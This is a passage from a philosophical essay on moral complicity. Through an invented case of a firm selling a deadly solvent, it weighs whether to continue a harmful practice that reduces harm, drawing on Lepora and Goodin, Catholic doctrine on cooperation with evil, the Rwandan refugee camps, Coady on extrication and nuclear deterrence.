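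Morgen illustrates well the forgetting that Arendt warns about. Pauer-Studer reports that his membership of the SS repeatedly affected his moral sense, and that he never clearly condemned Germany's military attacks, even after the war. But Arendt is describing what tends to happen to people who stay, and some may be able to guard against it. Our safety manager, for example, could publish the number of people the solvent killed each year next to the number she believed she had saved.

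In 1823 British campaigners founded a society for the mitigation and gradual abolition of slavery. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked their approach in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824). She held that enslaved people had a right to immediate freedom, so every year of delay wronged them further. She also thought gradualism was bad tactics, because it gave the planters time to resist and let public feeling cool. She compared people who bought West Indian sugar to receivers of stolen goods and urged them to stop buying it.

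Historians can assess what gradual measures achieved, but even if Heyrick was right, her case differs from our firm's. She wanted Parliament to free everyone in the colonies together, which is like closing both solvent firms. The sugar boycott asked individuals to stop on their own, but a family that gave up sugar did not hand anyone over to a crueller planter. She therefore did not have to say what someone should do when more people will die if he stops alone.

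Gary Francione, an American law professor, made the related argument in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that animal advocates should not campaign for welfare reforms in farming, such as larger cages. He thinks that because the law treats animals as property, it protects them only as far as this suits the people who profit from using them. Reforms may also make customers feel better about eating meat. Francione accepts that causing less suffering is better than causing more, but he thinks this no more entitles people to use animals than treating slaves kindly would entitle a master to own them.

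His point about customers could matter to our firm. If the reformed solvent gained a reputation for safety and attracted so many new buyers that total deaths rose from 60 to 85, more people would die than if the firm had left. Whether reforms have this effect is a factual question, and the answer may differ between meat and solvents. If the firm's reforms do have this effect, someone who judges by results will also tell it to leave.

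### Clean hands and other people's lives

Suppose that the reforms do not attract new buyers, that the safety manager has not forgotten anything, and that our firm closes anyway. In the following year, 80 people die instead of 60. The owners can truthfully say that none of them died from our firm's solvent. A critic will reply that the owners avoided wrongdoing themselves but that 20 more people died as a result.

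Arendt's account of those who refused to serve the Nazis seems at first to be open to this charge. She wrote that they refused because they could not have lived with themselves as murderers, and that they did not expect refusing to improve the world. This reason is close to the objection from integrity and is just as weak when other people's lives are at stake.

Thomas Hill gave a better answer in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979). He thought that a person has a reason to denounce a great injustice even when doing so will change nothing. By speaking out, she dissociates herself from the wrongdoers and takes the side of their victims. She may do this because she cares about the victims and what she stands for, without being preoccupied with her own moral record. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, similarly argues that people may have a duty to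 speak out against an unjust war even if doing so will not stop it. She suggests that the duty is strongest in a democracy, where those in power have at least made a show of asking for people's opinions.

Hill's answer works well for the packer, who can take the smokers' side by resigning from the cigarette factory without making anyone worse off. It works badly for our firm, because the owners would be expressing solidarity with the people who live near the solvent by putting them in greater danger. Those people might well prefer a less dangerous gesture. The safety manager would also have to consider the 15 people a year who would die if she resigned in protest.

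A different reply is that the firm should stop because of what it owes to the people it would kill. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* contrasts two cases. In both, Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she is late. In the first, she passes Wilfred, who is injured and will die unless she stops to help. In the second, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get to the hospital only by driving over him. Whatever she does in either case, one of them will live and the other will die. Maria may perhaps drive past the injured Wilfred, but it seems plain that she may not run over the healthy one. The healthy Wilfred has a claim that she should not kill him, and if she respects it, she is thinking of him and not of her own purity.

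In the same way, the 33 people whom our firm's solvent would kill have a claim against our firm. The other 53, whom the rival would kill if our firm left, have that claim against the rival. They can ask our firm only for protection, which most deontologists think is a weaker claim. Someone who rejects this distinction has to accept unwelcome conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if doing harm were no worse than allowing it, there should be no objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever this would reduce total deaths in a war.

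This is the best argument for stopping, but our firm has a strong answer. Wilfred would be mad to want Maria to cross the bridge, whereas everyone who lives near the solvent is safer if our firm stays. If the claim not to be harmed belongs to the residents, they can waive it, and it would be odd to insist on it for their sake when they want the firm to stay.

It therefore matters whether anyone has asked the neighbours. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably agree, but she must ask a patient who is awake. The firm can ask its neighbours too, and if it never has, it is assuming a permission that only they can give. It could give them its figures, let them hire their own experts to check them, and ask whether they want it to stay. A million people will not all agree, but if the great majority asked it to stay, the case for closing would be much weaker. The firm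 would still owe something to those who refused.

Few defenders of this view would say that one must stop whatever the consequences. If 20,000 more people a year would die if our firm left, instead of 20, most would let it stay but say that it still wronged the people it killed. They would then be weighing the wrong of taking part against the good of staying, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much weight to give each.

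## The view that complicity comes in degrees and can be outweighed

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin made the most detailed attempt at this weighing in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their book begins with a young soldier who asked Lepora, after a medical talk in a war-torn country, whether he should use condoms when he committed rape. She said yes, because a condom might at least spare the woman an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. But she wondered whether her answer made her complicit, and whether she should have lied about condoms in the hope of deterring him.

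Lepora and Goodin ask four questions about such an act, in order: whether it could contribute to someone else's wrong at all, whether the agent is responsible for contributing, how much blame she deserves, and whether the act was nonetheless the right thing to do. They think the act can be right whatever the answers to the first three questions. Complicity is always wrong "pro tanto", which means that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but other considerations may outweigh it.

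### Owners and contributors

On this account, people whose own acts make up the wrong are more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals and hold each fully responsible, just as each partner in a business is liable for all its debts. Our firm's owners are co-principals, because the wrong consists in selling the solvent and they sell it. If there are ten owners, each is responsible for all 33 deaths that our firm's solvent causes, not just a tenth of them. An owner may still argue that staying is the lesser evil, but he can't say he deserves less blame because he only helped. A sales director who signed the contracts would probably be in the same position even if she owned no shares.

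The safety manager sells no solvent, so she is at most a contributor. Lepora and Goodin hold that someone is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another person's wrong and knows, or should have known, that she is contributing and that what he does is wrong. Unlike Kutz, they do not require her to join in what the group does. A person who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. So if the manager's work helps keep the firm in business, she can't clear herself by saying she never felt part of it. But this shows only that she has "a case to answer", and she may have a good answer.

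### What makes a contribution worse

Complicity is worse when the wrong it contributes to is worse. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells a component for an atomic bomb to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses its bomb on thousands of civilians. Other things being equal, the sale to the second government is worse.

The seriousness of the wrong matters here, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. Suppose a man threatens to kill another man's wife unless the husband shoots a different woman, and the husband shoots her. The husband has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so the man who threatened him may deserve more blame. Similarly, our safety manager would not be less to blame merely because the owners had an excuse.

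A contribution also counts for more if the wrong depends on it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution "definitely essential" if the wrong could not happen without it, and "potentially essential" if the wrong would depend on it in some circumstances. A back-up assassin is potentially essential, even if the first assassin's shot kills, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. They measure how central a contribution is by taking all the ways the wrong might come about, weighting each by its probability, and working out what share of the total requires the contribution. They do this from the standpoint of someone who has yet to act, because morality should help people decide what to do.

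If many other people must still make choices before the wrong occurs, the contributor is further from it and less to blame. But an early act can matter a great deal if nobody can reverse it. Blame can also depend on whether someone helps make the plan or only follows it. The safety manager follows the owners' plan to sell solvent. But if they had been thinking of closing the business and she persuaded them to reform it instead, she would be one of the plan's makers.

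Someone who is coerced, or who could not have known what her act would lead to, may not be responsible at all. Someone who wants the wrong to succeed is worse than someone who merely knows that she is helping it. Lepora and Goodin treat sharing a wrongdoer's purpose as a matter of degree, since a person may share some of the wrongdoer's purposes and not others.

### The formula

Lepora and Goodin say that blame for complicity is a function of four things: the badness of the wrong, the agent's responsibility, the extent of her contribution and the extent to which she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Written out, the formula is:

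blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

If responsibility is zero, so is blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but blameless. If shared purpose is zero, the first term remains, so a person can still be to blame for helping with something she detests.

The formula gives odd results if taken too literally. It would assign blame for complicity to someone who shared a murderer's purpose but could not have contributed to the murder, although Lepora and Goodin deny that such a person is complicit. One should therefore use it only after establishing that the act could have contributed. The second term also omits the badness of the wrong, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless one allows for the difference when scoring the purpose.

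Suppose our firm needs a safety certificate to trade. There is a four-in-five chance that any competent manager could obtain it, and a one-in-five chance that only the safety manager could. Her contribution, measured by its centrality alone, is then 0.2. She acts freely and knows what the firm sells, so her responsibility is 1. If we measure badness by the 33 deaths our firm's solvent causes, and she does not share the owners' purpose, the formula gives her a score of 1 × 33 × 0.2, or 6.6.

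This is a rough measure of how much she has to answer for, not a number of deaths, so we cannot subtract it from the 15 lives she saves. To decide whether she should stay, we have to compare the 60 deaths a year if she stays with the 75 if she leaves. If the firm lost its certificate because she left, the rival would fill the gap and 80 people would die, so that possibility only strengthens her case for staying. Saving 15 lives a year seems a good enough reason for a reluctant contribution of this size, so she acts rightly even though she is complicit.

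Lepora and Goodin's best-known example of this is Oskar Schindler. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, compares him with another of their examples, a taxi driver who knowingly drives bank robbers away for a share of the money. Schindler manufactured armaments for the Nazis, but he employed more than 1,200 Jewish workers who would otherwise have faced deportation and almost certain death. The driver contributed to a much smaller wrong, but the only benefit to weigh against it was his share.

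A safety manager who owns shares in our firm and hopes that sales will grow might save the same 15 lives as a manager who hates the trade. On this view she is more to blame, but it does not follow that she ought to resign.

This view can differ from the view that continuing is right when leaving would be worse. Suppose the manager's successor would be nearly as good as she is, so that 61 people would die if she left and 60 if she stayed. Someone who counts only deaths will tell her to stay to save one life, while someone who gives complicity its own weight may say that she can leave, or even that she should. It isn't clear which answer Lepora and Goodin would give. They say that when every option is wrong, the best basis for choosing is the consequences. If only deaths count as consequences, their view will usually lead to the same choice as the simpler one, though the two would still differ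 on whether the manager has anything to answer for.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians developed an older way of grading complicity, which they call cooperation with evil, to help priests judge what they heard in confession. Rubio (2017), in *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, describes the version in the manuals that trained American priests in the twentieth century. Cooperation is "formal", and never justified, if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. It is "material" if her act is good or indifferent in itself and she foresees, but does not intend, that it will help the wrongdoer. A proportionate reason can justify material cooperation. The reason must be weightier when the wrong is graver or the help is closer to it.

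Some of the manuals had a further category, immediate material cooperation, for acts that practically merge with the wrongdoer's own. In these manuals, such cooperation was usually wrong whatever the helper intended, with some exceptions for people under duress or in hardship. A worker who fills drums with solvent for sale comes close to this kind of cooperation, but the safety manager, who fits better valves to the drums, does not.

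Her cooperation is material if she wants only to protect the neighbours and foresees that her work will help the firm to sell. The manager who owns shares and wants sales to grow is probably cooperating formally. Lepora and Goodin would assign her more blame and then ask whether the 15 lives outweigh it, but under the Catholic rule no number of lives would make her cooperation permissible while she kept that aim. The rule is much less harsh than it sounds, because she could sell her shares, stop hoping for more sales and go on fitting valves.

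Excluding one kind of cooperation altogether leaves people less room to weigh harms and benefits in their own favor. But the rule depends on what a person intends, and people can describe their intentions in flattering ways. Our firm's owners could say that they aim at profit and not at anyone's death. If the wrongful aim were killing, a manager who shared all their hopes for the business would be cooperating only materially. That can't be right, so the wrongful aim has to be selling the deadly product.

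The rules also don't specify which acts are evil. Rubio points out that shop owners who don't want to supply same-sex weddings have worries similar to those of people who won't buy clothes made in sweatshops, though the two groups seldom agree on other issues.

### Voting for a law that still permits the wrong

The Catholic debate closest to the solvent case concerns legislators. In his letter *Evangelium vitae*, which condemned abortion as the killing of innocent people, John Paul II (1995) considered a parliament that could not repeal a permissive abortion law but might replace it with a more restrictive one. He concluded that a legislator whose absolute opposition to abortion was well known could support proposals to limit the harm the law did. He called this a "legitimate and proper attempt to limit" the law's "evil aspects", not illicit cooperation. Catholic Answers' *Limiting the Harm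 of Abortion Laws* takes him to mean that such a legislator may vote for the more restrictive law. Readers who don't share his view of abortion can still follow the argument.

Other Catholics read the passage more narrowly. Rodríguez Luño, in *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law*, begins by asking whether the passage is about partially repealing a law or reducing harm. The Catholic website Super Flumina rejects as "faulty" an interpretation that would let members of parliament vote for pro-abortion legislation to limit harm and save lives.

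The best-known dispute is between the legal philosopher John Finnis and Colin Harte, a British writer who had campaigned against abortion. Suppose the existing law allows abortion up to 24 weeks and a bill would lower the limit to 16. Harte argued that the new law would itself be unjust to those it leaves unprotected, and that nobody may vote for an unjust law, even to replace a worse one. He thought the Pope had not permitted such a vote. Finnis replied that what a legislator does by voting depends on what she is choosing to bring about. She votes for the bill to prohibit abortions between 16 and 24 weeks. The earlier abortions are already legal, and she would prohibit those too if she could.

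The same disagreement could arise over a bill that bans the old solvent but permits the reformed one. If the bill passed, 60 people a year would die instead of 100. Finnis's reasoning seems right here, because a legislator who votes for the bill takes no protection away from anyone. Anyone the reformed solvent kills would have been in at least as much danger without her vote.

Harte's position is more attractive when a bill protects most people by leaving out a particular group. Suppose the bill banned all sales of solvent except near one poor town. The residents could complain that the legislators had bargained them away, and Harte wanted legislators to stand with the people a law leaves unprotected. Finnis could answer that the town had no protection before. But if the firms then sold more solvent there, the town would be worse off, and his defence would be much weaker.

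This debate gives our firm's owners little support. They choose to sell, whereas the legislator sells nothing and, on Finnis's account, chooses only to prohibit. John Paul II also required the legislator's opposition to be well known. To meet that condition, the owners would have to be known for wanting to end the trade they make their living from, and companies that defend staying in a harmful business don't usually have that reputation.

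### The Rwandan refugee camps

In 1994 the Rwandan army and its militias led a genocide that killed, by Lepora and Goodin's figures, between 500,000 and one million people in 100 days. When they lost the accompanying war, they fled the country and used propaganda, fear and threats to drive a large part of the Hutu population ahead of them. More than two million people left. The men who had organised the killing took charge of the refugee camps in Zaire, Tanzania and Burundi. They stole aid, trained recruits, murdered opponents and used the refugees as a human shield.

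Aid agencies had to work through these men to reach anyone. The United Nations refugee agency asked for lists of people who needed food, and militia leaders drew up the lists. When the camps became more dangerous, the agency hired 300 people as a kind of police force and let the camp leaders choose them. The aid agencies disagreed about whether to stay on these terms. The French section of MSF withdrew at the end of 1994, while other sections stayed into 1995.

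Lepora and Goodin think that the agencies were complicit. The organisations knew, or should have known, that the militias were stealing supplies, although one nurse's remark, "I close my eyes and I treat people," might describe an individual worker. The agencies were not co-principals, because handing out food is not using people as a shield, and they did not all contribute equally. Lepora and Goodin consider the original decision to set up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians definitely essential to the abuse, because the militias could not have ruled camps from which they were excluded. That decision was also practically impossible to reverse once everyone had settled in. An agency's supply of food or water was at most potentially essential, and only if the militias stole the supplies and might have needed them.

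Lepora and Goodin then ask whether the agencies should have refused to help. In July 1994 cholera broke out among the 850,000 refugees at Goma, in Zaire, and they report that it killed more than 80,000 people in ten days. They think medical help at the height of the epidemic was clearly right, even though it strengthened the militias. In other cases the harm done through complicity would exceed the good, and an agency should refuse. So MSF may have been right to come in July, and its French section right to leave a few months later, when the epidemic had passed and the militias were firmly in control.

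It is harder to say whether the sections that stayed were wrong. If one agency left and others took over its clinics, its departure would neither abandon the refugees nor weaken the militias. Weakening the militias would probably have required most of the agencies to leave together, or threaten to.

Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, thinks "complicity" is the wrong word for what such agencies do. It makes their intentions seem worse than they are, puts their staff on the defensive, and may frighten them into leaving people they ought to help. Her own term, "spattered hands", meaning hands that other people have dirtied, lets an agency admit and regret its part without concluding that it must leave.

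Rubenstein agrees with Lepora and Goodin more than their vocabulary suggests, since they also deny that a complicit agency must leave. Her term, "spattered", is less insulting to a nurse in a cholera ward. But an agency that keeps supplying food after it learns where the food is going has made a choice, and "spattered" makes this sound like something that merely happened to the agency. The term fits our safety manager less well because, though her purpose may be as good as the nurse's, the firm pays her out of its earnings from the solvent.

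### Who sets the weights

The safety manager's score of 6.6 depended on her having a one-in-five chance of being indispensable, and she could easily have persuaded herself that the chance was one in fifty. The formula also has no set weight for shared purpose, which will hardly matter if it can add at most 1 point but will outweigh everything else if it can add 100. There is no fixed rate at which lives saved make up for complicity, either. A participant who wants to stay can therefore adjust the figures until they justify staying. Konrad Morgen, the SS judge, for example, could have used a high estimate of how many murderers he would convict.

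Hugo Slim, a specialist in humanitarian ethics, admired the book, but in his review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, he called the framework "a bit clunky" and expected some readers to find the approach too liberal or too consequentialist.

The weights can't justify everything. If two people knowingly help with the same wrong, and one contributes more and also shares its purpose, no positive weights will make her the less blameworthy. Nor can any weights justify a firm that stays without reforming, since it sells a deadly product and more people die than if it had left. The choice of weights becomes a problem in mixed cases, where staying does more good but also involves more wrongdoing. Most of the cases people argue about are mixed.

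Lepora and Goodin can give two answers. First, their account is mainly meant to make people notice that they are complicit, a point Slim stresses. By setting the threshold so low, they hope that an organisation will realise it has a case to answer before it is too deeply involved to change course. Second, nobody should look only at the total. Lepora and Goodin observe that a balance of +2 may come from 4 units of good and 2 of bad, or from 1,002 units of good and 1,000 of bad, and that anyone who sees no difference between these has missed something of great moral importance. They call this the "moral gravity" of a situation. Our firm, which kills 33 people so that its rival kills 53 fewer, has the same total of 20 lives saved as a firm that saves 20 people and kills nobody, but the two cases look different.

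Both answers help if the participant explains her reasoning to someone else, but they do little to stop her from deceiving herself in private. Lepora and Goodin rightly say that telling when the good outweighs the wrong takes careful evaluation, but Morgen would no doubt have said that he had been careful.

Lepora and Goodin's discussion of torture suggests a better safeguard. A doctor may know that if she treats a prisoner, his torturers will be able to continue. Lepora and Goodin think she should respect his wishes and treat him if he asks her to, even though this makes her complicit. In *Complicity and torture* (2017), Henry Shue accepts that complicity can sometimes be right, but objects that torture may destroy a prisoner's ability to make such a decision. In their reply, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2016), Lepora and Goodin answer that a doctor who refused to treat him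 for that reason would be abandoning him to his fate. If the torturers were trying to reduce him to the state of a child, she might also be reinforcing their message.

If they are right, the person who suffers the wrong should have a large say in whether the help is worth the complicity. When our firm asks its neighbours whether they want it to stay, it could also ask how many lives the safety manager would have to be saving for them to prefer that she stay rather than resign and campaign for a ban. Their answer would give her a threshold that she hadn't chosen to suit herself, even if she disagreed with it.

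## The view that one may continue only as a way of getting out

If staying does more good than harm this year, it will probably do so next year too. Our firm could therefore decide to stay every January and, after fifty years, have killed 1,650 people with its own solvent. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady suggested a stricter permission, under which someone may keep doing wrong for a while, but only as a way of stopping. He discussed this problem of extrication in *Escaping from the bomb* (1989), a chapter on nuclear deterrence, and again in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands.

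### Ending an unjust war

Coady's main example is a politician who inherits an unjust war and wants to end it. Suppose the war kills 50 civilians a month. If the new government withdraws its troops at once, a militia will massacre 1,000 people who sided with them. In six months the army could move most of these people to safety, and the militia would kill only 200. In a year it could move a few more, and the militia would kill 150. Including the civilians killed in the war, 1,000 people die if the government withdraws at once, 500 if it withdraws after six months and 750 after a year. The government therefore has a good reason to continue for six months, but no reason to continue for another six.

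Coady's remarks suggest four conditions, though he does not list them. The government must admit that the war is wrong, since otherwise it has nothing to get out of. Stopping at once must be worse for the victims than continuing. The continuation must be temporary. And the government must try to change the circumstances that make continuing necessary, for example by removing belligerent officials from the defence ministry, rethinking the alliances that helped to cause the war, or giving up the colonial policies behind it. Coady thinks that a politician's appeal to necessity "should ring hollow" if she makes no such effort.

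The second condition is easy to stretch. Coady allows a government to continue a war partly in order to make withdrawal "politically possible". If parliament would reverse a sudden withdrawal and send the troops back, waiting may well spare the victims a longer war. But if the president is only afraid of losing the next election, he is letting foreigners die to protect his career.

Coady also applies the idea to people trapped by their own earlier decisions, so the owners who founded our firm can appeal to extrication just as someone who inherited it can. The founders have more to answer for, because they could have stayed out of the solvent trade, but a sudden exit would endanger the neighbours equally whoever began the business.

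A conscript in an unjust war who only tries to limit the damage is not yet extricating himself. Coady says the conscript would be if he also looked for chances to desert. Similarly, our firm's reforms do not show that it is trying to leave the solvent trade.

### Emergencies and second-best choices

In a 1973 article, the American political theorist Michael Walzer used the phrase "dirty hands", which he took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. One of his examples was a leader who orders the torture of a suspected terrorist in the hope of saving hundreds of people. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a serious wrong, for which he ought to face some penalty. Walzer later restricted this defence to a "supreme emergency", in which the survival of a whole community is at stake. He thought the danger of a Nazi victory justified the British bombing of German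 cities early in the Second World War, even though the bombing was gravely immoral.

Walzer's leader does wrong because the wrongful act itself may achieve something, such as finding a bomb. Coady's politician no longer expects anything good from the war and continues only because stopping suddenly would be dangerous. Coady also complains that writers on dirty hands tend to treat the emergency as fixed, when the leader may be able to change the conditions that produced it. Our firm could not use Walzer's later defence, because a difference of 20 deaths a year does not threaten a community's survival.

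Walzer's example also shows how a practice can outlast its justification. He thought the later bombing of German cities was simply immoral, but he gave no date for the change. Coady takes him to mean roughly the end of 1941. If that is right, the bombing had gone on without justification for more than three years by the time of the raid on Dresden.

Cécile Fabre's "second best" justification, from her 2022 book on espionage, permits less than extrication does. In her example of a state that plans an unjust war, it justifies spying that might spare civilians, but not the war itself. It would likewise permit our firm to fit safer valves to its solvent drums, but not to sell the solvent. Extrication would permit the sales for a limited time.

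Fabre's idea that such spying still carries a moral taint resembles Walzer's view of the guilty leader, which some philosophers find confused. Kai Nielsen argues that someone who chooses the lesser of two evils may feel guilty but is not guilty. His objection has less force against Fabre, because the state in her example could have called off the war, which would have been better than spying carefully. When someone continues only in order to get out, the taint seems to depend on how they became involved. A politician who opposed the war and ends it as fast as she safely can has little to reproach herself with, but one who started it is still guilty even if she manages the retreat well.

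### Nuclear deterrence and the Catholic Church

Nuclear deterrence is the policy of preventing attack by threatening retaliation that could kill millions of civilians. The most familiar moral objection, according to McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology*, is that the policy involves intending to do something terribly wrong if the threat fails, and that this intention is wrong even if nobody ever fires a missile. McMahan rejects this argument but thinks there are other strong ones against deterrence. Unlike the solvent trade, deterrence may never kill anyone, but it does expose people to a serious risk. For decades the Catholic Church accepted it only as something to get out of.

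In June 1982, John Paul II told the United Nations special session on disarmament that deterrence based on a balance of forces could still be morally acceptable "as a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament", though not as an end in itself (*Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, 1982). He set no deadline for disarmament, and while he regretted the absence of a supranational authority of the kind Pope John XXIII had wanted, he concluded that negotiation was the only realistic course. This left the nuclear powers to judge their own progress. By his own account, there had been very little improvement in the four years since the previous special session.

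The Catholic bishops of the United States applied his judgement to their own government in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance and drew three conclusions from it:

- Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so a government may not plan to fight a prolonged nuclear war or to "prevail" in one.
- A government may keep enough weapons to deter an attack but may not seek superiority.
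- Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, and people should judge every new weapon or change of strategy by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops also held that a government may not intend to kill innocent people as part of its strategy. American officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops learned that American plans included 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone, and the officials agreed that a large exchange of strikes on such targets would kill almost as many people as a deliberate attack on cities. The bishops condemned such strikes as disproportionate but still accepted deterrence. Some of their colleagues warned that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and that people might use even a conditional acceptance to defend an arms build-up. The bishops conceded in their letter that this worry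 was reasonable.

According to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the bishops had said in an earlier statement that if hope of successful negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them. But people can keep hoping for success even after many negotiations have failed. John Paul II (1988) acknowledged that the 1982 session had not achieved the desired results, blamed this largely on East-West tension, and encouraged the delegates to try again.

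After the Cold War, Catholics disagreed about whether nuclear deterrence was still permissible. In *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* (1993), the American bishops noted that some people wanted them to withdraw their permission, because the Soviet threat had gone and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to give up their weapons. The bishops decided that their 1983 judgement was still a useful guide. In 1998, according to the Berkley Center's *Clear Moral Guidance Toward Nuclear Abolition*, 75 American bishops who belonged to the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA condemned deterrence, saying that the government had not made the required progress towards disarmament. The Vatican's representative at the United Nations had gone further in 1997, saying that deterrence, which had been permitted as a step towards disarmament, "prevents genuine nuclear disarmament" (quoted in University of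 Notre Dame, 2014).

In 2017, thirty-five years after John Paul II's message, Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*. *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* (Davenport, 2017) reports that Francis had not firmly condemned possession before.

### What went wrong with the permission

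There was no agreed way to judge whether the condition of progress had been met. In 2014 a Vatican official said that the nuclear powers had not fully met it, though the magazine America pointed out in its report that the United States and Russia had by then substantially reduced their stockpiles. Those reductions can be called progress if the test is the number of warheads, but they may show very little if the test is whether the governments mean to give up their last one. John Paul II's wording does not settle which test is right, and the Church had no inspectors and no power to enforce a finding.

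Francis also did not say in his address when the permission ended. He gave the danger of accidents as a reason for condemning possession, but the American bishops had already mentioned accidents and computer errors in 1983. One could conclude that deterrence was never acceptable. A more charitable explanation is that a risk tolerable for a few years may not be tolerable for several decades. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would be about 5 per cent over five years and 30 per cent over 35. Accepting the first risk in order to get out does not commit someone to accepting the second.

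It would be unfair to blame the Church for the delay. The nuclear powers would probably have kept their weapons whatever a pope said, so we can learn little from the history about whether the permission slowed disarmament. The conditions also did some good, because they allowed the 75 bishops to argue that the policy had failed by a standard the Church had already accepted, although the bishops could do no more than protest.

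Defenders of deterrence can reasonably reply that a deadline might have caused the war that everyone wanted to prevent. If the United States had promised in 1982 to give up its nuclear weapons by 1990, whatever the Soviet Union did, the Soviet government would have had little reason to negotiate. It could have waited, then attacked or threatened a country that was unable to respond. John Paul II had himself said in 1980 that nuclear weapons had "probably" prevented a major war, and the American bishops did not advocate unilateral disarmament. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) still thinks that some risk is unavoidable, because a weapon that could never be used would not deter anyone and one that was too easy to use would be very dangerous.

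The reply is stronger if the wrong involved in deterrence is mild. Gregory Kavka points out in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that a wrongful intention to retaliate may prevent serious offences without harming anybody. A government that keeps such an intention for another year has less to justify than one that fights an unjust war for another year.

Some dispute that leaving early would have been more dangerous. *Immoral Risks* (2009) repeats an estimate from the early 1980s that a nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided nuclear war after the United States had disarmed. On that estimate, deterrence reduces expected deaths only if it makes war less than one-fifteenth as likely as it would be after disarmament. If the yearly chance of war under deterrence were 1 in 1,000, for example, the chance after disarmament would have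 to be above 15 in 1,000. Nobody knows either probability, and the comparison leaves out the freedom of the countries that deterrence was supposed to protect.

The reply seems to me too strong to dismiss where it concerns a fixed date for disarming unilaterally, but it is much weaker as a defence of having no dates at all. A government could have set a date for ending nuclear tests or for submitting its plans to outside review without leaving itself defenceless. The American bishops recommended something similar, which they called independent initiatives. One side takes a limited step for a defined period and may reverse it if the other side does not respond. They cited President Kennedy's announcement in 1963 that the United States would stop testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a limited test ban the next month, and a treaty followed.

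### A plan for the solvent firm

Our firm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If it promises to leave in five years whatever happens, 20 more people a year may die after it leaves, but if it promises to leave only once it is safe to do so, it may never leave.

The solution is to make leaving less harmful. So far the firm has tried to reduce the 60 deaths a year that occur while it stays. Suppose it improves its own solvent further, so that only 50 people die. If 80 would still die without the firm, leaving would now result in 30 additional deaths a year instead of 20, and each successful reform would strengthen the firm's argument for staying. A firm that wanted to get out would also try to reduce the 80 deaths. It could give its safety designs to the rival and help its customers switch to a harmless substitute, so that the rival had fewer to take over.

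| What our firm has done | Deaths a year if it stays | Deaths a year if it leaves | Extra deaths from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reforms so far | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Further improvements to its own solvent only | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Shared its designs and helped customers switch | 55 | 55 | 0 |

With these invented figures, the firm that shares its designs can leave without causing any more deaths. Someone who judges only by results will object that 55 people then die each year, when 50 would have died if the firm had spent the money on its own solvent and stayed. Those five extra deaths a year are a real drawback of extrication, and a defender of the view has to say that the firm should accept them in order to stop killing people itself. The objection would disappear if the firm could afford both programmes and together they reduced the yearly deaths after it left to 50.

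A credible plan would begin with a public admission that the firm has no right to go on selling solvent indefinitely. It would then set a date for each step, such as handing over the designs within a year and moving half the customers to the substitute within three. In the meantime the firm would build no new plants and look for no new customers. Brownlee, in her review of Coady's *Messy Morality*, quotes his remark that a person with an ideal "acts now in the light of that ideal", and a firm that kept expanding would not be acting in the light of a world without its product. The firm would also campaign for a law to close both itself and its rival. It could try an independent initiative too, by withdrawing its most dangerous grade of solvent for six months and inviting the rival to do the same.

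The owners should not profit from the delay. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze argues that when leaders commit a wrong they consider necessary, they and their citizens owe restitution to the victims. Our firm could put its profits from the solvent into a fund for the families of the people it kills. This would compensate the families and remove the owners' main reason to keep concluding that it is not yet safe to leave.

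Someone other than the owners would have to decide whether the firm was keeping to the plan. The neighbours could appoint a panel with its own experts and access to the firm's records, and the owners could give the panel the legal power to close the plant. The panel would use that power if the firm missed its deadlines without good reason, or once the firm could leave without anyone dying as a result.

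The safety manager can make her own plan to leave by training a deputy to do the job as well as she does, so that her leaving wouldn't make anyone less safe. If she has been indispensable for ten years and has never trained anybody, she is probably not trying to leave.

The plan also needs a final date. Even if the rival is still selling and lives are still at stake on that date, the firm should close unless the panel, after consulting the neighbours, asks it to continue for another fixed period. John Paul II's permission for deterrence lasted until someone in authority withdrew it 35 years later, whereas this permission would lapse unless the people at risk renewed it. They might renew it several times, and the firm might still be selling solvent in twenty years, but it would have had to persuade them each time that it could not yet leave safely.

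## Whether one's own refusal to stop can count as a fixed fact

Our firm's owners might refuse every plan for leaving. Suppose the rival has accepted the owners' standing offer and will close on the day they do. Nobody will die if both firms close, so the owners can no longer say that leaving would lead to 20 more deaths a year. They say instead that they will never close, and that since the firm will carry on anyway, it is best to carry on with the reforms, which reduce the deaths from 100 a year to 60.

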